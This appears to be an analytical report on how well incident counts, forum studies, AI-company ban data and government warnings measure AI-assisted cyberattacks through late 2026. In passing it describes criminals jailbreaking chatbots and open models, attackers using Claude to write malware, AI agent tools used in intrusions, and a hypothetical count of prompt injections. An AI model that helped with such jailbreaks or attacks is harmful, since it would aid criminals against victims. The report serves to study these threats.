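The number of attacks nearly triples while the number of reported incidents falls slightly, because attackers have switched to methods that victims seldom notice or disclose. An analyst who counted the two kinds of attack separately would see the change.

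Even a constant number of false reports distorts the growth rate, because it adds to the count instead of multiplying it. Suppose a database contains 100 attacks wrongly blamed on AI and 10 that really used it. If the real ones double to 20, the total rises by only 9%, from 110 to 120.

Because some incidents are reported late, counts for the most recent period are too low. For this reason, the program that Mengesha and colleagues built to search incident databases leaves out the latest three months. Three months is too short for some cases, such as the wrongful arrest from 2021 that reached the AI Incident Database in 2026.

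Analysts can test whether a bias was stable by recounting both periods under the same rules, or by using only contributors who supplied data in both. They can also calculate how much the reporting rate would have to change to explain the whole trend. For example, if recorded attacks double while exposure grows by half, the harm rate seems to have risen by a third. A rise in the reporting rate from 10% to 13.3% would produce the same increase with no change in the true rate, and few databases are consistent enough to rule that out.

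### Incidents per unit of AI use

Insurers would like an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to approximate one by comparing the growth of incidents with the growth of AI use from 2023 to 2025. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and his co-authors include insurers, academics and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

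They set each data series to 1 in 2023 where they had figures for that year, and averaged the series into two indexes:

| Index | What it combines | Value in 2025 (2023 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | AI Incident Database entries, lawsuits, OpenAI's content moderation figures, and Anthropic's account bans and child-safety reports | 3.77 |
| Use | Users of ChatGPT and Gemini, messages to ChatGPT, text processed by AI models, and companies' spending on those models (counted twice) | 19.26 |
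| Incidents relative to use | The first index divided by the second | 0.196 |

Incidents nearly quadrupled, but use grew so much faster that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues checked whether this result depended on any one data series. When they left out each series in turn, the rate still fell by between 69% and 89%. When they left out two at a time, it fell in 35 of 36 combinations, and they traced the exception partly to missing data for 2023.

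These checks show that the fall doesn't depend on one odd series, but they cannot detect a bias that several series share. Reported incidents divided by exposure equal the harm rate multiplied by the reporting rate, so a large enough drop in reporting would produce the same fall. Trout and colleagues themselves suspect that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would exaggerate the improvement. The company figures may have the opposite bias, because they include harm that moderators prevented and rise when a company gets better at finding abuse.

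The size of the fall also depends on which series the researchers compare. Incidents in the AI Incident Database fell by 91% in two years relative to companies' spending on AI models. The only comparison within a single company covers OpenAI from 2024 to 2025. Its moderation figures rose 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT rose 5.8-fold, so the moderation figures fell by about 12% relative to messages.

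Trout and colleagues say their result indicates a direction but is not definitive, partly because it rests on three yearly data points. It is even weaker evidence about attacks, because the lawsuits include copyright disputes and most AI use gives an attacker no opportunity. If millions more people ask a chatbot for recipes, incidents per message will fall even if the system is just as easy to exploit.

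The ratio also doesn't measure severity. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more serious, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. If incidents per unit of use fell by 80% while the average loss per incident grew tenfold, the expected loss per unit of use would double.

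## What large samples show about how attackers use AI

An incident rate, even a reliable one, doesn't show how attackers use AI. Larger samples show their ordinary behaviour better than the best-known cases do, though each sample covers only some kinds of attacker.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched an archive of criminal forums at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre (*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, 2026). Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues studied nine fraud communities on Dread, a forum on the Tor anonymity network (*All the Pieces Matter!*, 2026). Guru, Moix and Klein analysed 832 Claude accounts that their employer, Anthropic, had banned for malicious hacking (*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, 2026). Verizon compared data on 793 of Anthropic's cases with the breaches in its own records.

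| Sample | Who can appear | Who is missing | Data end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | People who post on open cybercrime forums | Closed groups, most state hackers, anyone who stays silent | December 10, 2025, with an extension to July 10, 2026 |
| Sundriyal and colleagues | People who post in nine fraud communities on Dread | Users of other forums, private messages | January 2026 |
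| Guru and colleagues | Claude users whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail | Undetected users, people who use other companies' models or run open ones | March 2026 |
| Verizon's breach records | Organisations whose breaches reached one of its contributors | Victims of undetected attacks, individual victims of fraud | October 2025 |

Anthropic's and Verizon's figures on AI use come from the same company's logs, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Anthropic's version adds one month of data.

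### Do chatbots turn beginners into hackers?

The Cambridge archive contains more than 100 million posts from over 15 years. Hughes and colleagues searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 10, 2025. Because "model" and "prompt" have many other meanings, this total is not a count of discussions about AI, let alone of crimes. Software grouped the threads into 122 topics, and the researchers identified 11 of these as related to AI. They read about 3,200 of the 97,895 threads closely.

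The researchers found little sign that beginners on these forums were describing their first successful hacks. We would expect such posts if chatbots had made hacking much easier to learn. Until late 2024, sellers often advertised "Dark AI" products such as WormGPT, chatbots without safety rules that had supposedly been trained on hacking material. Forum users mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future, and many reviewers found the products unhelpful. People who claimed to have developed one of them eventually admitted that anyone could get the same results by jailbreaking ChatGPT.

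Experienced programmers did save time with ordinary chatbots. One had tried ten scripts for listing the subject lines of his emails before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. But several users warned that someone who can't read code won't notice the chatbot's mistakes or know how to ask for a correction. When one user explained how to use the Chinese model DeepSeek to hide malware from Windows' built-in protection, another joked that attackers like him would make a threat analyst's job very easy. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone on the forums using AI to find a new vulnerability.

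One reason for the lack of uplift is that beginners could already buy finished attack programs on forums or get them for free. A beginner who can download one gains little from a chatbot that helps him write a worse one. Hughes and colleagues add that a lack of technical skill seldom held cybercrime businesses back. Their owners struggle more to find customers, avoid detection and turn stolen goods into money.

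Much of this evidence rests on what forum members didn't post, and people may use AI successfully without writing about it. The researchers reply that members make money by selling tools and guides, so a method that worked would soon have been on sale. They did see many such posts about spam and fraud, where AI had changed how people worked. The lack of similar posts about hacking is therefore fairly good evidence about the forums' regular users, but weaker evidence about skilled criminals, who may profit more from keeping a method secret.

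Anthropic's data seem to point the other way. Guru and colleagues matched each banned account's activity to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of hacking techniques, and found that the median account had used Claude for 16 of them. They suggest that five years ago such breadth might have indicated a well-funded, mature operation. Skill made little difference to the number of techniques. *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) gives averages of about 16 for the least skilled users and about 20 for the most skilled.

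The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic's figures record what people used Claude for, while the forum posts describe whether the results were any good. A beginner could ask for help with 16 techniques and fail at all of them. Verizon explains that the count includes techniques Claude only wrote code for, as well as those it carried out. A single program that hides itself, searches a computer for files and sends them to the attacker would therefore count as several techniques.

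Anthropic could help show whether beginners gained real ability by publishing the share of its least skilled users who broke into a real system. That share would still need to be compared with the share among beginners who used ready-made tools instead of AI.

### Spam, fraud and routine coding

Hughes and colleagues found AI used mostly in schemes that already depended on volume. Forum members filled websites with AI-written text, pushed the sites up Google's rankings and collected advertising revenue. Others sold AI-written e-books, ran fake social media accounts or promoted worthless cryptocurrencies. Members who ran romance scams or sold sexual chats under a false identity used AI for messages, pictures and voices. One seller wrote that he answered customers in a cloned voice and, if they demanded proof, appeared on video calls with a live deepfake.

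These schemes still took a lot of work. Spammers edited AI text by hand so that Google would not lower their sites' rankings, and people who ran fake accounts added random delays so that the accounts would look human. A typical small business of this kind might earn a few hundred dollars a week.

AI also reduced some of the same people's income. Spammers complained that Google's AI summaries were keeping visitors away from their sites, and romance scammers complained that lonely people were talking to chatbots instead. Many spammers responded by publishing more pages. If each page earns half as much as before, a spammer has to publish twice as many to earn the same, so a large rise in AI-generated spam may bring in no extra money.

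Sexual harassment is a clearer case of new harm. In 2023 one seller offered to turn photographs of any woman into fake nudes for $1 each. Hughes and colleagues consider AI-assisted harassment a more urgent problem than AI-assisted hacking. They suggest tracking the prices of such services to measure how well AI companies' safeguards work, since buyers will pay less for something they can easily make themselves. Prices also depend on demand and the number of sellers, so a price change may not reflect a change in how well safeguards work.

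### A misleading sample, and what changed in 2026

Most of the threads that Hughes and colleagues read closely (2,603, or 81%) were ones that a language model had flagged as being about AI-assisted coding or hacking. The researchers drew another 300 at random from across the forums and the period, and 300 more from across the topics.

About four in five flagged threads were relevant, but the model's more detailed labels were almost always wrong. It labelled 106 threads as cases where AI had helped someone overcome a barrier and 244 as cases where AI had changed how someone worked. A researcher who trusted these labels could have reported 350 successful uses of AI, most of which people had not described in the threads.

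The flagged threads were also longer than the others and mostly about coding. The researchers warn that these threads alone would have given a "wholly misleading" picture. The random threads showed other, far more common uses of AI, which the model had not selected because its instructions didn't mention them.

A targeted search is better than a random sample for finding rare success stories. By the rule of three, if none of the 300 random threads described a certain kind of success, as many as 1% of all 97,895 threads, or about 980, could still do so. The model was told to prioritize success stories, and the researchers still found few among the threads it flagged, which strengthens their conclusion about beginners. But the model discarded 97% of the threads, so it could have missed some.

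A late section of the paper extends the data to July 10, 2026. The larger collection has 175,290 threads posted since November 2022, about 77,000 more than the original. If all the additional threads were posted after the original data ended, that is about 11,000 a month, compared with 2,600 a month before. Some of the increase could come from forums that the Cambridge centre recently added to the archive.

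From January 2026, forum members began to use Claude for coding on a large scale, as legitimate programmers did at about the same time. They mostly used it to write the ordinary software that a criminal business needs, such as websites. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Some people used AI agents, mainly to do dull administrative work and run fake accounts. A common kind of thread began with someone announcing a finished AI-assisted project and ended with complaints that nobody would pay for it.

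Although the amount of AI use had changed a great deal, Hughes and colleagues' main finding was still that only people with existing skills were coding effectively with AI, and that it had not caused any major disruption to hacking. Their advice to governments and the police was still "don't panic".

The evidence for 2026 is weaker than for the earlier period. The researchers read 575 threads from the extended collection, and the language model had flagged 548 of them. The sample therefore favours discussions of coding, the activity that seemed to have grown. A separate count of every thread in the collection shows a rapid rise in mentions of Claude in early 2026, so the growth is probably real, but the 575 threads can't show how coding compares with other uses.

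### Preparing an attack and carrying one out

Both the forum posts and the banned accounts suggest that attackers use AI mostly before an attack. Guru and colleagues found that 560 of the 832 accounts (67%) had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, which means moving between computers inside a victim's network.

AI may be a normal part of live attacks even though only 6.5% of the banned accounts (54 of 832) used it to move through a network, because an attacker has to get into a network before moving through it. If only 10% of the account holders broke into one, that would be 83 people, and the 54 would be 65% of them. Anthropic would have to publish how many of the 832 got into a network for readers to know the actual share.

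Sundriyal and colleagues divided fraud into six stages and assigned each of nine communities on Dread to one stage. They searched 373,024 posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026 for 32 AI-related terms, such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake".

| Stage | Communities | Posts and comments | With an AI term | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical capability | Hacking | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
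| Getting stolen data | Carding, skimmers | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Sharing techniques | Fraud, refunds | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forging identities | Fake IDs, forgeries | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction of money | Money laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

The execution and extraction stages therefore account for 8 of the 1,102 posts and comments with an AI term, partly because their two communities are small. Size doesn't explain the whole gap, though. At the average rate for all nine communities, these two would have had about 52 such posts and comments. The hacking community raises that average a lot, but even at the average rate for the other eight, they would have had about 24.

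These counts of mentions are a poor measure of use, though. The count includes a post asking whether ChatGPT is any good, but misses a fraudster who writes every message with ChatGPT and never mentions it. The stages are also rough labels for communities. Deceiving victims is surely part of carrying out a fraud, but someone who uses AI to do it would probably discuss it in the general fraud community, where it would count under "sharing techniques". The eight mentions show that people in the banking and money-laundering communities hardly talked about AI, but fraudsters could still often use it on their victims.

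Sundriyal and colleagues found that discussion of AI on Dread grew sharply after ChatGPT's release, from 83 mentions in the 58 months before it to 1,019 afterwards. In the hacking community, posts about AI got no more replies than other posts. In the communities for stolen data, where AI came up less often, posts about it got a median of eight replies, compared with four for other posts. The researchers interpret this to mean that hackers had come to see AI as routine while it was still a novelty in the stolen-data communities.

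The attack techniques are mostly old. For each technique in Anthropic's data, Verizon counted how many programs in MITRE's catalogue already used it. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique used by one known program or none. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers speed up and scale up familiar techniques that defenders already know how to detect. The method can't find completely new techniques, because it counts only those already in the catalogue.

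Verizon's breach records offer a rare way to check whether AI has made phishing more successful. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, but its share of the ways attackers got in has barely changed in several years, so better-written emails may not be fooling more employees. If the total number of breaches is growing, though, a stable share would still mean more breaches through phishing. The records also can't be used to tell whether AI has helped criminals deceive individuals.

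The results are easy to misreport. Verizon's report gives a median of about 15 AI-assisted techniques per attacker, but its website presents this as the number of different attack techniques that generative AI now supports. Guru and colleagues counted 482 different techniques across all 832 accounts.

### Are the banned users becoming more dangerous?

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user appeared to pose, Claude's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Anthropic concluded that attackers were using AI in later, more complex stages of their operations.

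Better detection might explain part of this rise, as the researchers acknowledge. But if the mix of users had stayed the same all year, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times as good at catching riskier users, relative to low-risk ones, to produce the second figure. That is a large change for six months, so users' behaviour probably did shift, though perhaps by less than the reported rise.

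The score also measures concern about an account and doesn't predict whether its attacks would succeed. Someone who develops working malware can score highly without using it. Verizon reports that fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts it studied were in the high or critical categories, so nearly all of the rise seems to have been from low to medium risk. Verizon describes the factors behind the rating a little differently, so the two sets of categories may not match exactly.

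Anthropic's researchers add that the number of attackers using AI is growing. Their sample can't show this, though it may well be true, because they included only the banned accounts they could describe in enough detail. The same rule may have affected their finding that 80% of the accounts had used Claude Code. Claude Code runs programs for its users, so it probably leaves a fuller record than a short conversation, and its users would be more likely to qualify for the study.

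Counting techniques also misses what made some attackers dangerous. GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, got the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, although several low-risk users used more. The researchers attribute the difference to the software the group had built around Claude, which let it link many steps with little human help. They want MITRE to add categories for such behaviour to its catalogue. Until it does, investigators who describe attacks only by technique may record automated and manual campaigns in the same way.

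### What an AI company cannot see

An AI company can see what forums and victims can't show, including the instructions users give, their failed attempts, and people who haven't attacked anyone yet. But it usually can't follow an attack after the user copies the code and leaves, so it may never learn whether there was a victim. It also can't see work done with another company's model, and it may mistake a careful criminal for a programmer or a security tester.

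The largest gap is in open models, which criminals can run privately without risking a ban. Hughes and colleagues report that after late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks for the leading chatbots were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Some began to share jailbreaks for open models instead, which keep working because developers can't update a copy on someone else's computer.

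Forum users also complained that these models were slower and much less useful. The researchers therefore consider the safeguards on commercial models a success, because the extra effort and cost discourage small-time criminals, even if determined ones can get around the safeguards. This benefit shrinks as open models improve.

If attackers switch to open models, a company's figures can look stable while the problem grows. In this invented example, the number of attackers using AI rises by half, but the company bans the same number of accounts each year:

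| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers using AI | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Running open models privately | 400 | 1,000 |
| Using the company's model | 600 | 500 |
| Share of those users whom the company catches | 50% | 60% |
| **Accounts banned** | **300** | **300** |

The most skilled attackers may also be the first to leave and run their own models, in which case the company's sample would increasingly consist of beginners and careless people. Its researchers might then conclude that attackers are becoming less capable.

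Several AI companies could reduce the problem by publishing figures that use the same definitions, but none of them would see private use of open models. Evidence of such use has to come from seized computers, servers that attackers left unprotected, or malware that contains instructions to a model.

### Attacks on AI systems

The forum samples contain much less discussion of attacks on AI systems than of attacks that use them. Hughes and colleagues found no practical discussion of how to exploit the AI tools that businesses have adopted, apart from a few posts about insecure websites built with AI. Posts about tricking companies' chatbots mostly repeated news stories. Sundriyal and colleagues searched Dread for a group of terms covering prompt injection, jailbreaks, custom chatbots and ways to get past identity checks. They found 77 matches for the whole group in eight years.

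Forum members did try to influence what chatbots tell other people. Spammers shared ways to get ChatGPT to mention their brands, such as planting recommendations on Reddit, which chatbots often use as a source. One claimed to own more than 30% of the sources a chatbot used for questions about his niche, though this had not yet brought him any visitors. Planting text like this isn't necessarily prompt injection, because the text may be false or biased without containing hidden instructions. But both work because strangers can write what an AI system reads.

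The IBM and Semperis surveys of victims suggest far more attacks on AI systems than the forum posts do, but the surveys' categories are much broader than prompt injection. The forum samples also probably miss skilled attackers, so the true frequency of prompt injection could be well above what the posts suggest and well below the survey figures.

A useful measurement would separate attempts from results. Suppose that researchers scan 10 million web pages and find hidden instructions to AI systems on 1,000 of them. On 900 of those pages, the instructions are jokes or requests for chatbots to recommend a product. AI agents read the other 100 pages a total of 50,000 times in a year and follow the instructions 500 times. In 480 of those cases, the agent lacks the permissions to do any damage, and the other 20 cause harm.

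Suppose a scan of the web finds 1,000 pages containing prompt injections, and AI agents read those pages 50,000 times, obey the injected instructions 500 times, and cause harm 20 times. A headline could report any of these four figures as the number of prompt injections. The number of pages shows how often people try, while the 1% rate at which agents obey shows how well they resist. If attackers doubled the number of malicious pages while developers halved the rate at which agents obey, a scan would suggest that the danger had doubled, although the harm had stayed the same.

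### Where the samples agree and conflict

The samples agree most on how attackers use AI. Forum members write ordinary code with it, banned users mostly prepare familiar attacks, and the breaches Verizon studied show no sign that AI has made phishing more successful. Because these sources miss different things, their agreement is fairly good evidence that AI had not transformed most hacking by the end of 2025.

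The evidence conflicts most on fraud. Sundriyal and colleagues found hardly any talk of AI in the communities that deal with the last stages of fraud, but they also cite FBI figures for 2025 of more than 22,000 complaints involving AI and over $893 million in losses. One possible explanation is that victims notice deepfakes and fluent messages that fraudsters see no need to discuss. Another is that organised groups that don't use open forums commit the most damaging frauds. Hughes and colleagues suspected this was true of deepfake fraud against companies, which forum members discussed mainly as news.

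Forums can show how widely small-scale offenders have adopted a tool, but they are a poor guide to total harm. If 1,000 forum members each steal $500 with AI's help and one organised group steals $5 million, the group accounts for 91% of the losses but may not appear in the sample.

The samples also differ from expert judgements about what AI can do. The International AI Safety Report (2026), published on February 3 with contributions from more than 100 experts, says AI can help with many steps of an attack, including finding targets and writing malicious code. But it says fully autonomous attacks are still limited, because AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people (quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*). In research, the systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what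 they had done and failed to recover from simple errors.

That judgement soon became outdated, at least for tests, when models completed AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. No staff were watching for intruders in those tests, so the experts' doubts may still apply to well-monitored networks.

Other findings may also be out of date. None of the samples extends past July 10, 2026, and OpenAI released the two models that solved AISI's harder range after that date.

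| Finding | Evidence up to | What happened later | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models are too slow and weak for most criminals | December 2025 | The NCSC warned in November 2026 of attacks using cheap open models | Probably not |
| Few attackers use AI inside a victim's network | March 2026 | Anthropic's September report described several who did | Unclear, since Anthropic chose those cases for being unusual |
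| Beginners gain little from AI | July 2026 | Newer models need less guidance | Unclear |
| Attackers mostly use AI for familiar techniques | February 2026 | The NCSC saw no new abilities in the autumn attacks | Probably |
| Small offenders use AI mainly for spam, fraud and routine code | July 2026 | AI agents became cheaper and more capable | Probably, though they may now automate more of the work |

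The finding about beginners matters most for future risk, because there are many more beginners than experts. It rests mainly on the fact that beginners couldn't recognise or correct a chatbot's mistakes. An agent that tests its own code and fixes the errors removes part of that obstacle, even if its user learns nothing. Verizon also cautioned in the spring that its own "assessment might be obsolete by the time this report is finally published".

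## Did attacks really rise in autumn 2026?

The large samples of attackers' behaviour end in July 2026, shortly before officials in several countries began to report a sharp rise in attacks. Britain's NCSC described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, the FBI issued a similar warning, and Japanese companies reported breaches at about nine times the spring rate. Attacks may have become more common, but people may also have become better at noticing, labelling and reporting them.

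### From the June warning to the "marked rise"

| Date in 2026 | What officials reported |
|---|---|
| June | The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months |
| Late September | Software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably |
| October 6–9 | Japan's government warned the public and companies about data theft |
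| October 28 | Japan's privacy regulator published its count of breach reports |
| November 3 | The NCSC warned that an "unprecedented rise" in incidents might be coming, though experts had still seen no matching rise in exploitation |
| November 24 | The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September |
| December 5 | The FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure |

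The patching was on a new scale. Martin quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, as saying that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The project behind the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. This is good evidence that AI has made flaws easier to find, but the patching could lead to either more attacks or fewer. Each patch protects those who install it, but attackers can also study it to find the flaw in systems that haven't been updated.

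The NCSC's two November statements seem to conflict. On November 3, officials reported no matching rise in exploitation, but three weeks later they reported a marked rise in attacks. Timing may be one reason, because NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) is part of an annual review that covers the year to August 31, and the reported rise began just after that.

The two statements also concern different things. "Exploitation" usually means attacks through software vulnerabilities, while an AI-assisted attacker may instead guess a password or find a forgotten key. AI-assisted attacks can become more common without the total number of attacks rising, if criminals start using AI in attacks they would have made anyway.

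### What the NCSC observed

The NCSC's November 24 statement, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, was about AI-driven security-testing programs that attackers had used against real targets. Martin reports that the agency named Artex as the program then getting the most attention, and also listed Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. Some of the attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

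According to the NCSC, the tools that AI agents use offer "no new capability" to a typical attacker, yet the agents contribute to "an uplift in capability". Both can be true because anyone can download the scanners and password crackers, but an agent runs them faster, searches more thoroughly and costs little. The uplift would then come from speed and scale, as in Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign.

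Traces of a named program such as Artex on a server are much better evidence that an attack used AI than fluent emails or tidy code. But investigators who learned to recognise Artex in October would identify more AI-assisted attacks in November even if attackers had changed nothing.

The NCSC also described these programs as noisy, meaning that defenders can detect them easily, so counts of detected attacks could exaggerate the rise. Suppose defenders notice 20% of attacks run by hand and 80% of those run by AI agents. If attackers run 1,000 attacks by hand, defenders notice 200. If attackers then use AI agents for 300 of those 1,000, defenders notice 380 (140 run by hand and 240 by AI agents). The number of detected attacks nearly doubles, although the total number of attacks stays the same.

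Neither Martin nor Faisal reports any count of attacks from the NCSC's statement. The agency counts incidents, and TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* gives a total of 429 for the agency's previous review year. The NCSC could presumably publish how many incidents it handled from September to November, and how many of those it found an AI program in. Without these figures, "marked" might mean a rise from 5 cases to 20 or from 50 to 200.

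The agency's view is still some evidence, because it hears from victims across many sectors and doesn't sell security products. However, its annual review announced £130 million for two AI-based defence projects. Its separate forecast to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, draws partly on classified intelligence, so the agency may know more than it can publish.

The FBI's warning adds some support for a rise. According to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026), the bureau had seen AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. But the FBI and the NCSC share intelligence and may be describing some of the same cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations. The NCSC's December statement on the abilities of new models doesn't show whether attacks rose, because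 it concerns what attackers could do.

### The breach at the European Commission

In October attackers compromised the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Martin writes that they "reportedly" used Artex. Martin also writes that the FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the program.

If the report about Artex is right, AI almost certainly took part in the attack, because the program runs AI agents. How much the agents contributed would still be unclear. A person might have bought a stolen password and used Artex only to look around afterwards, or Artex might have found the way in by itself. Timestamped logs of the program's commands could show which happened. The Commission could publish a summary of those logs without revealing what the attackers took.

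The breach shows that attackers using such programs may be able to get into a large and presumably well-funded institution. A single case is almost no evidence of whether attacks became more common.

### Japan's figures

Japan has the best data. Companies there must report certain breaches of personal data within three to five days of discovering them, according to *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the staff of Nippon.com. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* gives the number of reports that involved unauthorised access. The daily rates and percentages below are calculated from its figures.

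| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Affecting over 1 million people | Number affected unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 | 3% |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 | 7% |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 | 8% |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 | 5% |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 | 6% |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 | 19% |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 | 22 | 24% |

The daily rate of reports in October was 9.2 times the April to June average and 5.1 times the September rate. Reports had been rising since June, but slowly enough that the October increase doesn't look like a continuation of that trend.

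The most quoted number is the 260 million people affected since April, about twice Japan's population. *不正アクセスによる漏えい人数、半年余りでのべ2億6000万人に 日本人口の2倍超* (梅林, 2026) explains that this number counts a person again for each breach and includes cases in which data only might have leaked. It also leaves out many victims, because it excludes government bodies as well as banks and telecoms companies, which report through their own ministries.

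The table counts reported breaches, so failed attacks don't appear in it. Breaches can rise because attackers try more often or because a larger share of their attempts succeed, and the Japanese figures don't show how much each contributed.

### What each explanation predicts

The number of reported incidents depends on exposure, the harm rate and the reporting rate. At least five changes could have caused the October jump.

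| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| More attacks | Many recent break-ins at unconnected companies, including large breaches that would be hard to hide |
| Better detection | Many reports of break-ins that began months earlier |
| Looser labelling | More attacks attributed to AI, but no rise in the total |
| More reporting after warnings | A rise that starts with the warnings and consists mostly of small or doubtful cases |
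| Clustering | Many reports that trace back to a few suppliers or one shared flaw |

**Looser labelling** cannot explain the Japanese figures. The regulator counted breaches whether or not companies attributed them to AI, so blaming AI more readily would not have changed the total. Relabelling other breaches, such as misdirected emails, as unauthorised access would not have been enough to produce October's rate of 52 a day either. Jiji Press' *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025* (2026) gives 17,139 private-sector breaches of every kind in the year to March 2026, so relabelling all of them would have produced a rate of only about 47 a day.

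Better recognition of the programs is harder to dismiss as an explanation in Britain. The NCSC's claim is specifically about AI-assisted attacks, and at least part of the rise could have come from identifying more attacks as AI-assisted.

More reporting after official warnings probably contributed to the rise in reported attacks. A Japanese minister warned the public on October 6, ministries met on October 8, and the government issued an alert to companies on October 9, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). The privacy regulator had published its own alert on October 7. By October 12 the ruling party was speaking of a "state of emergency" in cyberspace, according to Stanciuc's *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* (2026).

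The reporting rules apparently stayed the same. 三村 (2026), in *個人情報保護委員会、大規模な情報漏えいを受け注意喚起 MFA・EDR・ログ監視など安全管理措置の見直し案を先行提示*, reports that the regulator's October alert previewed new security measures for April 2027, but mentions no change in what companies must report. However, the rules already covered suspected leaks, so nervous companies could have reported more doubtful cases without any rule change. The growing share of reports with an unknown number of victims suggests that some did.

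These doubtful cases account for only a small part of the rise. If we remove every report with an unknown number of victims from all months, the October rate is still 7.5 times the spring rate. September's increase also came before the October warnings.

The large breaches are stronger evidence against this explanation. Reports of breaches affecting more than a million people came in 18 times as often in October as in spring. If better reporting alone explained that, companies would have reported fewer than 6% of such breaches in spring, even though these are the hardest to conceal. However, this comparison is based on only 7 large breaches in spring and 22 in October, and some companies may have reported the highest possible number of victims before investigating.

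**Better detection** is harder to test as an explanation for the rise in reports, because the regulator sorts them by the month they arrived, not the month the break-in began. *2026年 情報漏洩・不正アクセスTier表* (2026), an unofficial list on the Japanese blog セカヤサAIブログ, includes both old and new break-ins. The one at the file-storage service Rakuten Drive ran from January to September, while those at a market research company and an online community service began on October 2 and October 5. The list isn't a random sample, but it shows that some of the autumn cases were new break-ins, not old ones that companies had only just noticed.

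Companies also don't usually become five times as good at detecting intruders within a month. They might have found many old break-ins at once by searching their logs after reading about other victims. In that case, a large share of the October reports would describe attacks from the summer or earlier, which the regulator could check.

The most serious alternative explanation is clustering, where one attack produces many reports. The regulator notes that when a supplier holding a company's customer data is breached, both the supplier and the company may report it. One attack on a supplier with 300 clients could therefore generate 301 reports. At the spring rate, 16 days would have brought about 90 reports. If each attack in October led to nine reports on average, 90 attacks would have produced almost the whole total.

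The regulator published no breakdown by supplier or by flaw, so the size of this effect is unknown. The blog lists a ransomware attack on October 7 that disrupted services for 495 companies and local governments using the cloud provider IDC Frontier. Even if all 495 had filed reports that the regulator counted by October 16, the remaining 335 reports would amount to 21 a day, or 3.7 times the spring rate. The number of counted reports from this attack must be lower than 495, since the count excludes local governments, but there may have been other clusters of related reports.

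Later data show how large a cluster can be. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that MM Research Institute, a Japanese research firm, counted 52 breaches in November at providers of cloud services to businesses, compared with fewer than 10 a month until the summer. On November 13, a single attack on KARTE, a service run by Plaid, led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If each filed a report, that attack would produce more reports than the regulator received from April to mid-October.

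A single shared flaw seems less likely than shared suppliers, because attacks that all used one flaw would have left a more uniform pattern. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office instead found several different weaknesses among the victims, including guessable passwords, badly configured websites and software with known flaws (梅林, 2026, *政府、相次ぐ情報漏えいで事業者に注意喚起 「基本的な対策が不十分」な事例を複数確認*).

More attacks therefore probably explain a substantial part of the rise in reports. The office described attackers who searched public websites exhaustively, broke in where they found an opening and quickly copied personal data. It reported that cases involving web systems had surged in October and spread well beyond online shops. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) lists an insurer, a discount retailer, a games publisher, a university hospital, a restaurant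 chain and an airline among those that disclosed possible leaks over two days at the end of October. Some may share a supplier, but together they look more like the results of a broad search for weak websites.

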